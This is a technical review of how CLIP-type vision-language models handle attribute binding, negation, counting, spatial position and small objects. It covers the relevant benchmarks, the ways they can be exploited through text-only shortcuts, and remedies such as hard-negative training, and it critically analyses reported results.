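In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that CLIP's embeddings contain information about binding, even if CLIP had no reason to learn it. They used three sets of computer-generated pictures, each showing two objects. One set had coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain background, and the other two had animals in unnatural colours or textures, such as a blue elephant and a red lion. But when a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) had to choose between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped, it was right 56%, 51% and 50% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

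The captions in this test name both objects, whereas those in the purple lemon test named only one. Koishigarina and colleagues consider naming only one unfair, because the false caption could cover more of the picture than the true one. Naming both objects removes that advantage, but CLIP still couldn't choose correctly.

They then trained linear probes on the same frozen embeddings. One probe read the colour of the cube, another the colour of the sphere, and so on, with separate probes for images and texts. On combinations of two objects that they hadn't seen in training, the image probes were right 95% to 99% of the time and the text probes at least 99%. The match score depends on much less than a probe can read. For an image embedding $u$ and the embeddings of the true and the swapped caption,

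$$s_{\text{true}} - s_{\text{swapped}} = u \cdot (v_{\text{true}} - v_{\text{swapped}})$$

The true caption can score higher than the false one only if $u$ records the colours along the direction in which the two text embeddings differ. If the image encoder uses one direction to distinguish a red cube from a red sphere and the text encoder uses a perpendicular one, the scores tie even though both embeddings contain the information. The image and text probes had learned directions that were far apart, with cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.20.

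If this is the problem, changing the direction of the text embeddings should help. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a matrix $A$ that is applied only to the text embedding, making the score $u \cdot Av$, and left both encoders unchanged. Accuracy in choosing between true and swapped captions rose to 94–97%, and the similarity between the two sets of probe directions rose to 0.65–0.78.

### How far the probe results go

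These results are good evidence that CLIP's embeddings contain binding information, but less of it than the raw numbers suggest. Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with random guessing, which would name one of eight colours correctly 12% of the time. A better comparison is a model that knows both colours in the picture but not which object has which. In the set with cubes and spheres, the two objects have the same colour in one case out of eight, and in the rest such a model would be right half the time:

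$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{7}{8}\times\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 56\%$$

They also trained control encoders only to report which colours were present. Probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for texts, compared with 96% and 100% for CLIP. The control therefore kept some binding information, although its training did not require it. A network that turns a short caption into hundreds of numbers will probably preserve much of the caption's structure by default. CLIP's 30-point lead on images is clear, but its lead on texts is only 15 points, and much of the binding information found there may have little to do with CLIP's training.

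The animal pictures also need caution, because in one of the two sets the animal on the left was always blue or grassy and the one on the right was always red or stony. A probe could therefore get the attribute from the animal's position. Koishigarina and colleagues made the other set to remove this pattern, and the image probes still reached 95% on it.

A probe for the colour of cubes also can't answer "brown" unless it has seen brown cubes in training. The probe had already seen each object with its colour, and only the combination of a brown cube with a red cylinder was new. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix on an earlier dataset that held back some pairs of object and colour, its accuracy on those pairs was 1.3%. After they mixed the data so that every pair appeared in training, its accuracy reached 94.3%. The embeddings may therefore have a direction for each familiar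 pair, such as "brown cube", rather than a general way of attaching any colour to any object.

Real scenes are also more crowded. With more objects, the image probes' accuracy fell from about 90% to around 60%, while the text probes' accuracy stayed above 80%. In a separate, more encouraging experiment, a linear classifier had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, which requires combining colour with shape. It was right over 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. CLIP's match scores with captions did no better than chance on the same pictures.

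Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix on COCO captions together with false versions made by shuffling the nouns and adjectives. On real photographs, it raised a small CLIP model from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribute test and from 63% to 82% on its relation test, but lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46%. Without the false captions, the ARO scores were 64% and 59%, which is practically no improvement. With the cubes and spheres, leaving out the false captions made no difference, probably because the set has only 192 combinations of two objects, so an ordinary batch will often include the same colours and shapes arranged differently. This supports the shortcut argument, because training with the same loss produced binding only when the batches required it, and batches of ordinary captions didn't.

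### Incomplete captions and separate encoders

The shortcut argument concerns which captions appear together in a batch. *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP* (2025) attributes poor binding to properties of the data themselves, one of which is that web captions leave out much of the picture. A model can't learn the colour of a plate in the picture from a caption like "my new red mug", no matter what else is in the batch. To learn binding from image-text pairs, it needs captions that name at least two objects and describe each differently.

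The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is the batch, larger batches or deliberately similar captions should help. If the captions leave out the attributes, there are none to swap, and someone must first write captions that include them. Schrodi and colleagues found that CLIP models favour whatever the captions usually mention, which fits the second explanation.

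Another line of work keeps the training the same and changes how the model compares image and text. CLIP reduces each to one vector before comparing them, although its encoders also produce an output for every image patch and every word fragment. According to Song and colleagues, *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) showed that matching regions of the picture with segments of the caption recovers accuracy on such tests without changing the encoders. If that is right, part of the failure comes from the final comparison.

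Song and colleagues developed their own version of this idea, called BindCLIP. It compares two captions by assigning their words to patches of the picture. With $C_{tp}$ for the similarity between word $t$ and patch $p$, it looks for the assignment $Q$ that maximises

$$\sum_{t,p} Q_{tp}\,C_{tp} + \epsilon H(Q), \qquad \text{with } \sum_p Q_{tp} = r_t \text{ and } \sum_t Q_{tp} = c_p$$

The term $H(Q)$ keeps the assignment smooth. The two conditions fix how much weight each word distributes and how much each patch can receive, so a patch assigned to "mug" has less capacity left for "plate". An ordinary comparison of words with patches has no such limit, so both words could match the same patch.

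Accuracy rose only slightly, from 53.8% to 57.2% on ARO's relations and from 61.6% to 63.5% on its attributes. To test whether the assignment mattered, Song and colleagues replaced it with one that distributed every word's weight over the patches in the same proportions. Accuracy on relations fell by about one percentage point, as expected if the assignment helped, but accuracy on attributes rose by about the same amount. The evidence that BindCLIP works by attaching attributes to the right objects is therefore weak, though assigning words to patches seems to help somewhat with relations.

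### Training with hard negatives

A more direct remedy is to add the missing comparisons to the training data. A hard negative is a wrong caption or image that differs from the right one only in the detail under test. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made hard negatives by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases in COCO captions, so that "the horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" could become a sentence about a horse drinking the grass. For each picture in a batch, they also added a similar photograph, chosen from the three with the closest CLIP embeddings. They trained a small CLIP model further on this data and called the result NegCLIP.

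The true caption now competes with all $N$ ordinary captions and all $N$ altered ones. If $s^-_{ij}$ is the match score of image $i$ with the altered version of caption $j$, the loss from images to captions is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau) + \sum_j \exp(s^-_{ij}/\tau)}$$

A model that can't tell a caption from its altered version now loses at least $\log 2$ on every pair, rather than on one in thousands. The loss in the other direction stays as it was because the altered captions have no pictures of their own. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained a second model on COCO without the hard negatives, to check how much came from the extra training alone:

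| Test | CLIP | Extra training only | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 59% | 50% | 91% |
| ImageNet, linear probe | 75% | 74% | 72% |

Training on COCO alone made the model worse at recognising the original word order, as we would expect if the shortcut argument is right. Adding the hard negatives raised accuracy by 40 to 50 points compared with that model, but modestly reduced performance on ImageNet.

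### What the improvement consists of

These tests are flawed because a reader can often pick the right caption without seeing the picture. Some wrong captions describe impossible events, such as grass eating a horse, and others are oddly worded, such as "green ball with a remarkable chair". A model trained to reject altered captions could learn to give such sentences low scores whatever the picture shows.

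ARO's results for individual relations suggest that NegCLIP partly learned to reject implausible captions. On "wearing", where the false caption is nearly always absurd, accuracy rose from 47% for CLIP to 99% for NegCLIP. On left and right, where both captions are usually plausible, it stayed at 50%. On "in front of", accuracy rose from 54% to 75%, but on "behind" it fell from 56% to 29%. Accuracy on those two relations combined was about 55% for CLIP and 52% for NegCLIP, so NegCLIP was no better at identifying which object was in front. Its answers may instead follow a habit of COCO captions, such as naming the more prominent object first. It would then correctly choose "the man is in front of the house" over its reversal, but wrongly choose "the man is behind the house" over "the house is behind the man".

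SugarCrepe, a benchmark that Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, was a response to this problem. They showed that models which see only text could exploit the false captions in earlier tests. For SugarCrepe's roughly 7,500 cases, a language model wrote fluent and sensible false captions, people checked them, and a further filter reduced the remaining differences between true and false captions. The false captions add something to the true one, replace something in it or swap two of its parts. The results of Koishigarina and colleagues for the two small models were:

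| Kind of false caption | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Something added | 73% | 87% |
| Something replaced | 80% | 85% |
| Two parts swapped | 62% | 75% |

Swaps test binding most directly. NegCLIP gains 13 points on them, a real improvement but far less than the 40 points it gains on COCO word order.

SugarCrepe has its own flaw, which Song and colleagues found when they compared BindCLIP with simpler methods. The false captions made by adding something are almost always longer than the true ones, and only 35 of those pairs have captions of equal length. A model that scores shorter captions higher will do well on these pairs without using the image. One simple method scored 1.8 points higher than CLIP on the whole benchmark but no higher on pairs with captions of equal length.

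Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues raised a different objection in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024). A hard positive is a slightly altered caption that is still true, such as "a crimson mug and a blue plate" for the breakfast table. If every altered caption in training is false, a model can learn to give all altered captions lower scores, including harmless rewordings. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work showed tests without hard positives had greatly overstated the benefits of training with hard negatives. For someone searching a photo collection in their own words, a model that scores unfamiliar phrasing too low may be a poor replacement for one that confuses colours.

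### Generated pictures with controlled captions

Generated pictures avoid some of these problems, because researchers can combine objects and colours freely and no combination is more plausible than its reverse. In *Auto-Comp*, Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026) made realistic pictures of everyday objects with Stable Diffusion, using 250 kinds of object and 20 colours. Other models checked that each picture had the right objects in the right colours, and these checks agreed with human judges in at least 94% of cases. The right caption could not be identified from the text alone, since a language model choosing between the captions without seeing the pictures got 51%, where guessing would give 50%.

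In one test, the false captions only swap the colours. In a harder one, they also repeat things, as in "a red mug and a red plate" or "a red mug and a blue mug". The table shows the results for pictures on a white background:

| Model | Two objects, swaps | Two objects, all mix-ups | Three objects, swaps | Three objects, all mix-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
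| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 57.3% | 35.2% | 13.9% | 2.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 70.6% | 49.1% | 15.9% | 11.0% |
| SigLIP 2 Giant | 74.0% | 54.3% | 18.8% | 11.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | 55.2% | 34.3% | 15.5% | 3.0% |
| NegCLIP ViT-B/32 | 59.5% | 35.1% | 18.2% | 5.5% |
| InternVL3-14B | 90.3% | 74.8% | 82.5% | 39.8% |

With a single object, the best models named the colour correctly about 90% of the time, so they can recognise colours. Larger and newer models match two colours to the right objects much better than CLIP's ViT-B/16, but with three objects every contrastive model is close to chance on swaps. People got about 96% right throughout. InternVL3, a chatbot that accepts images, also did well on swaps with three objects, so the pictures must show the colours clearly enough. NegCLIP beats the ordinary ViT-B/32 by only 4 points on swaps with two objects and by less than one point on the harder test. Most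 of its advantage on ARO doesn't seem to carry over to new pictures with neutral captions.

Sbrolli and colleagues also made a second version of many pictures, with the same objects and colours in a realistic setting, such as a photography studio, and a more natural caption. The added context made colour binding worse but helped with spatial relations. On pictures that exist in both versions, SigLIP 2 Giant's colour-binding score fell from 72.1% to 69.0% on swaps and from 52.3% to 41.8% on the harder test, while OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 at a higher resolution lost only 0.9 and 4.3 points. Over all the pictures, swap scores with two objects were higher with context, probably because different objects and colours had passed the checks in each version. Sbrolli and colleagues attribute the worse colour binding to the clutter of other colours in a realistic scene, which is plausible, but the captions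 changed too.

They also examined which false captions the models chose in the harder test with two objects. Captions with swapped colours accounted for 46.9% of the errors, and captions that repeated a colour or object accounted for the rest. Sbrolli and colleagues take this as evidence of a problem beyond bag-of-words behaviour. For SigLIP models, however, swaps made up slightly more than half of the errors, and for all the models these shares depend partly on how many false captions of each kind were available. The rule for generating captions combines every choice of two objects with every choice of two colours, allowing repeats, which gives 16 captions. If the rule is applied literally, two of these are true: the original and the same caption with its halves reversed. Of the other 14, two swap the colours and 12 repeat a colour or object. On average, each swapped caption accounted for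 about 23% of the errors and each caption with a repeat for about 4%.

So CLIP wrongly chooses a swapped caption about five times as often as one with a repetition, as we'd expect from a bag-of-words model. But this doesn't explain why it ever chooses the caption with a repetition. "A red mug and a red plate" leaves out the blue, so it covers less of the picture than the true caption, and a good bag-of-words model would reject it. CLIP's failure to reject it may have more to do with its difficulty detecting what a text leaves out than with binding.

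### Whole captions and their parts

When a model fails on a long caption, it may have failed to combine the parts or to recognise one of them in the first place. Gandhi and colleagues compared the two possibilities using captions built from Visual Genome's labels. For "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room", they made several false versions by replacing one element at a time, for example the sofa with a chair. They then tested each element alone, with "There is a sofa in the image" against "There is a chair in the image". A model passes the first test if the whole caption scores higher than every false version, and the second if it gets every separate comparison right. The difference between the two pass rates is the cost of putting the parts together:

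$$\Delta = \text{share with all parts right separately} - \text{share with the whole caption right}$$

The average differences, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Objects and attributes | Objects and relations | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 2.4 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| NegCLIP | −2.7 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| CE-CLIP | −20.3 | −5.0 | −5.7 |

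For the first three models, whole captions were harder than their parts, but often only slightly. NegCLIP did better with whole captions than with parts when the captions contained only objects and attributes. CE-CLIP, another model trained with hard negatives, did better with whole captions throughout. This could mean that such training teaches a model to use the rest of the caption as context. But both models also trained on false versions of full captions, so the short test sentences may have been less familiar to them.

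Each false caption here replaces something with a thing that Visual Genome's labels don't mention anywhere in the picture, and none swaps two things. A bag-of-words model could therefore reject "a dark brown chair" just because there is no chair. The differences in the table measure how well a model handles several pieces of information at once, which binding requires, but they don't measure binding itself.

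Even without swaps, the models got worse as captions grew, though the effect depended on what was added. In captions with objects, attributes and relations, each additional attribute lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy at spotting a false attribute by 3.3 percentage points, while each additional object raised it by 1.8. The other models, including NegCLIP and CE-CLIP, showed much the same pattern for attributes. A model could therefore misjudge a detailed description of the breakfast table because it mentions five colours, even if the task doesn't require matching each colour to an object.

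## Absence, number, position and small objects

Someone might search for a photograph of a breakfast table with no cup on it, with three plates, with a cat under it or with a teaspoon at its edge. CLIP can recognise all of these objects and still rank the wrong photographs first, because its match scores reflect absence, number, position and small objects poorly.

### Absence

A CLIP model given the query "a table with no cup" tends to return pictures of tables with cups. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar query, "a car is present but no traffic light", on a large SigLIP 2 model. The five photographs with the highest match scores all contained a traffic light.

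The standard test is NegBench, which Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. It has about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. In one task, the model has to find a photograph from a caption that says both what it shows and what it lacks. In the other, the model has to choose the right caption for a picture from four. The right caption may affirm ("This image includes A"), negate ("This image does not include B") or do both. The absent objects are ones that often appear with what is in the picture, such as a cup missing from a kitchen.

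With COCO captions as search queries, OpenAI's CLIP ranked the right photograph among the first five results 54.8% of the time. Adding a negation to the captions lowered this to 48.0%. The drop is small because the rest of the caption still identifies the photograph. On the four-option questions about COCO, CLIP was right 39.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the other models did worse. Two medical models scored 16 and 33 points lower on chest X-rays when they had to choose between a finding and its negation instead of between two findings.

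On photographs from another collection, VOC2007, CLIP answered 82% of the questions correctly when the right caption was affirmative, but only 3% when it was negative. Suppose a picture shows a dog and no cat. The right caption is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong ones is "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" will choose the caption about the dog because there is a dog in the picture, so on such questions it will do far worse than guessing, as CLIP did.

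Newer encoders have the same problem. Kim and colleagues gave the COCO questions to three SigLIP 2 models, which scored between 23.9% and 27.1%, with the largest model scoring lowest.

Part of the cause is the training text, since people seldom mention what a picture lacks. Kim and colleagues cite a count that found a negating word in only 0.7% of LAION-400M captions, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that such captions often don't fit their images. A training batch also rarely contains both a caption and its negation, just as it rarely contains two captions with swapped attributes.

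Kim and colleagues argue that there is a deeper obstacle. An image can contain a cup or not, but it can't contain the opposite of a cup. Take two pictures that differ only in that one has a cup. If $\alpha$ is the strength of the cup in that picture's embedding and $\beta$ is the cup component of the text embedding, then

$$s_{\text{without cup}} - s_{\text{with cup}} = -\alpha\beta$$

The picture without the cup scores higher only if $\beta$ is negative. But the pictures that belong with "a table with no cup" contain no cups, so pulling the text embedding towards them doesn't push $\beta$ below zero. The best value for matching these pictures is zero, which means a cup has no effect on a picture's score.

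The argument explains why ordinary training doesn't teach negation, but it doesn't prove that one vector can't express it. Suppose that "table" and "cup" have directions at right angles. A bare table then has the embedding (1, 0), and a table with a cup has (0.71, 0.71). Three possible embeddings of the query give these match scores:

| Embedding of "a table with no cup" | Bare table | Table with cup |
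|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71), "no" ignored | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0), cup left out | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| (0.8, −0.6), cup counted against the picture | 0.80 | 0.14 |

The third embedding works, and contrastive training could in principle produce it, because the loss also pushes a text away from pictures that don't match it. Kim and colleagues reply that training on such mismatches would mostly teach the model a general response to the word "without", since that word appears in every example and any given object appears in only some. Their reply assumes that a text embedding is the sum of its words, but a transformer's output need not be. Tran and Rossetto cite a related proof that a single shared space can't represent any two of basic descriptions, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation with complete fidelity. But a model could fall short of complete fidelity and still do much better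 than 25%.

CLIP's text encoder registers negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) used a language model to negate 4,000 COCO captions, then trained linear probes to tell the negated captions from the originals. Probes at the fourth layer were at least 99% accurate for all three CLIP models. However, a probe could do this by detecting words like "no", so the result doesn't show that the encoder represents which object is absent.

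### Teaching CLIP to handle "no"

Alhamoud and colleagues added captions with negations to about ten million web images, after an object detector had checked that the named objects really were absent. They then trained CLIP further on several versions of the data. The first two columns give the share of COCO searches with the right photograph in the first five results:

| Further training | Ordinary captions | Captions with a negation | Four-option questions |
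|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original web captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Captions with negations | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Captions with negations and practice questions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Training on captions with negations raised the score on negated searches by 9.8 points, but training on the original web captions alone raised it by 6.5. The gap between scores on ordinary and negated searches shrank from 6.8 points to 0.7, which is a clearer sign of progress. The best result on the questions came from training on questions of the same form, so some of that gain may come from learning the test's format.

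Searches of this kind are also a weak test of negation because only one photograph counts as right for each caption, although several may fit. Sammani and colleagues therefore had a chatbot, Qwen3-VL, check whether the top result matched the rest of the query and whether the unwanted object was absent. CLIP's top result passed the first check 47.2% of the time and both checks 40.3% of the time. The CLIP model trained on NegBench's captions scored 49.9% and 43.8%, and NegCLIP, which was trained on swapped captions, scored 62.0% and 53.1%.

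NegCLIP, which Sammani and colleagues count as the clear winner, leads because it is better at finding the right kind of scene. Among top results that matched the rest of the query, the unwanted object was missing from 85% for CLIP, 86% for NegCLIP and 88% for the model trained on negations. CLIP's 85% suggests that most matching photographs didn't contain the unwanted object anyway. NegCLIP also had the advantage of training on COCO, the source of the test photographs.

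Kim and colleagues built a harder test, COCO-Confusion, to remove that advantage. For each query, the model ranks only photographs that contain the wanted object, some of which also contain the unwanted one. The largest SigLIP 2 model scored 61.5% in mean average precision. A random order would score about 50% if half the photographs were correct, and more if over half were, so SigLIP 2 may have done little better than chance.

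Their remedy leaves the encoders unchanged. A program finds the unwanted object in the query and removes its direction from the text embedding, which gives a corrected embedding $\tilde v$. The method then checks the image for the object separately. With one wanted object, and leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, the new score is

$$s' = \tilde v\cdot u - w\,\sigma\big(50\,(s_{\text{cup}} - s_{\text{table}})\big)$$

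Here $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1, and $w$ is one divided by the square root of the number of candidate photographs, or 0.1 for 100 of them. If "cup" scores 0.03 higher than "table" on a photograph, the penalty is 0.082, and if it scores 0.03 lower, the penalty is 0.018.

| SigLIP 2, largest model | COCO questions | COCO-Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 23.9% | 61.5% |
| Unwanted direction removed | 55.1% | 78.6% |
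| Separate penalty added | 81.0% | 87.1% |

Removing the direction helped a good deal, although Kim and colleagues' formula predicts a tie between pictures with and without the object. The simplified example suggests that this is because an embedding has a fixed length. Adding an object reduces the share that represents the table, so the bare table scores higher even when cups carry no weight in the query. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty also has a weakness, since "cup" can score highly when there is no cup. A saucer and a teapot might be enough to raise the score.

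Other methods treat the unwanted object separately or change the text encoder's output. *SpaceVLM* (2025) uses a small language model to split a query into what should and shouldn't be present. Sammani and colleagues shifted the text encoder's internal vectors in the direction their probe had learned. On 900 short queries, this raised the share of top results that passed both checks from 44.9% to 54.3%, about the same share as after training on millions of negated captions. *HANCLIP* (2026), which retrains several CLIP variants, reports larger gains on captions that combine presence and absence than on purely negative ones.

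### Number

A CLIP embedding may show that a picture contains plates without showing how many. In 2021, Radford and colleagues tested how well zero-shot CLIP could count simple objects in computer-generated scenes, and it scored 18.2 points below a linear classifier trained on the features of an ordinary ImageNet network.

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) introduced CountBench, a test of 540 web images, 60 for each number from two to ten, with captions such as "three purebred chihuahuas running on the beach". The model compares each image with nine versions of its caption that differ only in the number. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. A small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) was right 32% of the time, and its answers were off by 1.5 on average. Some of its right answers may not have required counting, since a caption about the moai statues at Ahu Akivi could suggest "seven" without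 the image. In searches, CLIP sometimes returned images with the requested numeral written on them, such as a "9" among eleven hearts.

The paper suggests two causes of CLIP's difficulty with counting. First, captions give exact numbers less often as the number of objects grows, because people write "a group of" or "many" instead. A search of LAION-400M for captions whose number matched the count of objects in the picture found over 158,000 examples for "two" and only about 100 for "ten". Second, the nouns are usually enough to identify the right caption, so training rewards counting very little.

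The remedy addresses both causes. The researchers collected captions with a number word and kept those where an object detector found that many of the most common object. During further training, each picture $i$ from this set also had to match its true caption better than a copy with the wrong number:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{count}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\log\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\exp(s_i)+\exp(s_i^{\text{wrong number}})}$$

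These pictures made up one thirty-second of each batch, and the rest were ordinary web pairs. The study also tested each part of the remedy alone:

| Further training of CLIP ViT-B/32 | CountBench |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web pairs only | 32.9% |
| Checked number captions, ordinary loss | 44.3% |
| Unchecked number captions, counting loss | 49.8% |
| Checked number captions, counting loss | 75.9% |

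Combining the two parts gained 43 points, more than the sum of their separate gains of 11 and 17. This supports both proposed causes, a lack of reliable examples and a lack of training that rewards using them. ImageNet accuracy was about a point lower than after ordinary further training.

The model would probably be less than 75.9% accurate at counting plates on a table. The researchers selected the test pictures with the same filter as the training pictures, and the ones showing many objects tend to be simple arrangements, such as rows of icons. Nobody tested numbers above ten. When prompted for two to ten of an object, an image generator using the improved text encoder drew the right number 50% of the time, compared with 20% using ordinary CLIP.

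These scores are from 2023 and don't apply to SigLIP 2. It learns partly by writing captions, which sometimes include a number, but none of the tasks that Tschannen and colleagues added focuses on counting, so its ability to count needs a separate test.

### Position

When a picture shows a cat under a table, CLIP may still score "a cat on a table" higher than "a cat under a table". Everyday photographs make this hard to measure, because a model can often pick the right caption from what is usual, such as a mug being on a table, without using the picture. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) avoided this problem in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* by taking their own photographs. Their What'sUp test has 820 pictures in sets of four. In half of the sets, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. In the other half, two objects of similar size stand on a black tabletop,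 one in front of, behind, left of or right of the other. The camera and lighting hardly change within a set, and the four captions differ only in the words for the position.

Guessing would be right 25% of the time on this test. A second test, with photographs from COCO, offers two captions, such as "left of" and "right of":

| Model | What'sUp | COCO positions |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 50.0% |
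| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0% | 47.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.1% | 49.5% |
| NegCLIP | 34.4% | 46.9% |
| X-VLM, larger version | 41.9% | 65.0% |
| People | 100.0% | 97.3% |

Even the scores slightly above 25% may not reflect any grasp of position. A model that always answers "on" gets one picture right in every set that includes "on". Kamath and colleagues therefore also counted how often each model got all four pictures in a set right. Every model did very poorly, and some gave the same one or two answers to everything.

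They also checked whether CLIP's image embeddings contain a consistent direction for position. If they do, subtracting "mug under table" from "mug on table" and adding the difference to "bowl under table" should give a result closest to "bowl on table". This worked in only 9% of cases, averaged over four CLIP-type models, but in 61% when the pictures differed in colour instead. The 9% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four pictures, probably because the starting picture, "bowl under table", was one of the candidates, and the result stays closest to it if the difference between the two mug pictures is small. The colour test also included the starting picture among the candidates, so the comparison still suggests that CLIP represents colour much more consistently than position.

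Training captions contain little information about position. Kamath and colleagues found common spatial phrases in about 0.2% of LAION-2B's captions. People rarely write "a fork to the left of a knife" when "a cluttered kitchen" is enough. When they do mention a position, it can be ambiguous. The left of a person in a photograph may be the viewer's left or the person's own, and "in front of a car" may mean nearer the camera or ahead of the bumper. Other phrases, such as "a house above the water", add little information because houses are nearly always above the water.

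Kamath and colleagues tried several remedies, but none made a dramatic difference. They replaced "behind" with the more common "in the background", corrected for how likely each caption was without the picture, and trained models further on position captions and on false captions with the wrong preposition. Training on similar false captions had worked well for counting, but the studies used different data and training methods, so their results don't show that position is inherently harder to learn.

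X-VLM did better than CLIP, which Kamath and colleagues attribute to X-VLM's training on marked regions of pictures. SigLIP 2's training also includes locating the regions that phrases refer to. This is a reason to expect it to score higher than CLIP did in 2023, but it doesn't show how much higher.

### Small objects and objects named late

A teaspoon at the edge of the table can have no visible effect on the match score because it is small, and the word "teaspoon" can have little effect because it comes late in the caption. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, studied the image and text encoders separately. They rendered scenes of two to five objects from a list of 72, with one object much larger than the rest, and wrote captions in the form "pizza and apple and desk".

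One test of the image encoder compared each scene's embedding with embeddings of pictures of single objects, to find which object in the scene was closest. In scenes with four objects, the large object was closest 65% of the time for OpenAI's CLIP and 78% for SigLIP. The percentages for the four objects in OpenAI's model are exactly what 15, 4, 2 and 2 cases out of 23 would give, so they may come from very few scenes.

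Abbasi and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they trained linear classifiers on the scene embeddings, one to name the large object and others to name the small ones. In scenes with two objects, the classifiers for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 named the large object correctly 99.8% of the time and the small one 41% of the time. For a large SigLIP model, the figures were 100% and 34%. Guessing among the 72 objects would be right about 1% of the time, so the embeddings keep some information about the small object, but much of it is lost or hard to extract.

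CLIP probably favors large objects because they cover more patches. Abbasi and colleagues measured the attention from the vector for the whole picture to each object and found that large objects received more. Other Vision Transformers had the same bias, so contrastive training isn't its only cause.

The text encoder favours the object named first. Abbasi and colleagues compared captions naming four objects with captions naming one. The closest single-object caption named the first of the four objects 50% of the time for OpenAI's CLIP and 58% for SigLIP, and the fourth less than 10% of the time for both. Linear classifiers given OpenAI's ViT-L/14 embeddings of four-object captions identified the first object correctly 87% of the time, the two middle ones about 31% and the last one 74%. The last object therefore has little influence on similarity, although it is fairly easy to identify from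 the embedding.

Abbasi and colleagues propose that the image encoder's bias toward large objects gives the text encoder a bias toward the first object named. In most of 200,000 pairs sampled from LAION, the caption named the largest object early. If the image embedding mostly reflects that object, training will give the first noun in the caption more weight. It fits this account that the text encoder's bias grew as an OpenCLIP model trained on more pairs, from two billion to ten billion. The bias also appeared in a model whose text encoder reads in both directions, while two encoders trained only on text slightly favoured the last object. No one has yet tested the proposal directly by training models on the same pictures with the order of the objects in the captions reversed.

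The two biases together can change which caption the model chooses. Abbasi and colleagues paired true captions with false ones in which an absent object replaced a real one. When the true caption began with the largest object and the false one began with the absent object, OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly 99.6% of the time on the rendered scenes. When those objects came last in their captions, its accuracy fell to 52.2%, and SigLIP's fell from 99.5% to 72.4%. On COCO photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.4%. Some of that drop may come from the phrasing, because the true captions were sometimes awkward, such as "Looking out the side of a car door window is an adorable dog", while the false ones kept the usual order.

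Training on false captions helped only slightly. NegCLIP favoured the first object about as much as CLIP did, and another model trained this way chose it 44% of the time instead of 50%. If the teaspoon matters in a search, it may be better to name it first and to compare the query with crops of the photograph as well as the whole. The bias towards large objects suggests that cropping should help, though Abbasi and colleagues did not test it. They tested the first SigLIP, and SigLIP 2 may behave differently.

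### CLIP-blind pairs and chatbots

Two photographs can differ in one of these details and still have almost the same CLIP embedding. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues called these CLIP-blind pairs. They looked for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, the encoder trained on images alone. People then described the differences, such as which way a dog was facing or whether a door was open.

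"Blind" is somewhat too strong a word. For two images and any text,

$$|s(x_1,t) - s(x_2,t)| = |(u_1-u_2)\cdot v| \le \sqrt{2 - 2\,u_1\cdot u_2}$$

At a similarity of 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.32, which is larger than most of the differences between labels in the earlier examples. A text or a linear probe could therefore still separate the two pictures if the difference between their embeddings lies in a suitable direction. A high similarity shows that the detail has little weight in the embedding, but the embedding may still contain it.

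Tong and colleagues wrote a question for each of 150 pairs of pictures and asked chatbots to answer it for both pictures. A pair counted only if both answers were right. People got about 96% of the pairs right, while GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, got about 39%. Chatbots built on CLIP encoders also tended to fail on the kinds of detail that CLIP's match scores missed. These scores don't describe current chatbots. Sammani and colleagues, for instance, relied on the newer Qwen3-VL to judge whether an object was present because they consider such models good at simple yes-or-no questions.

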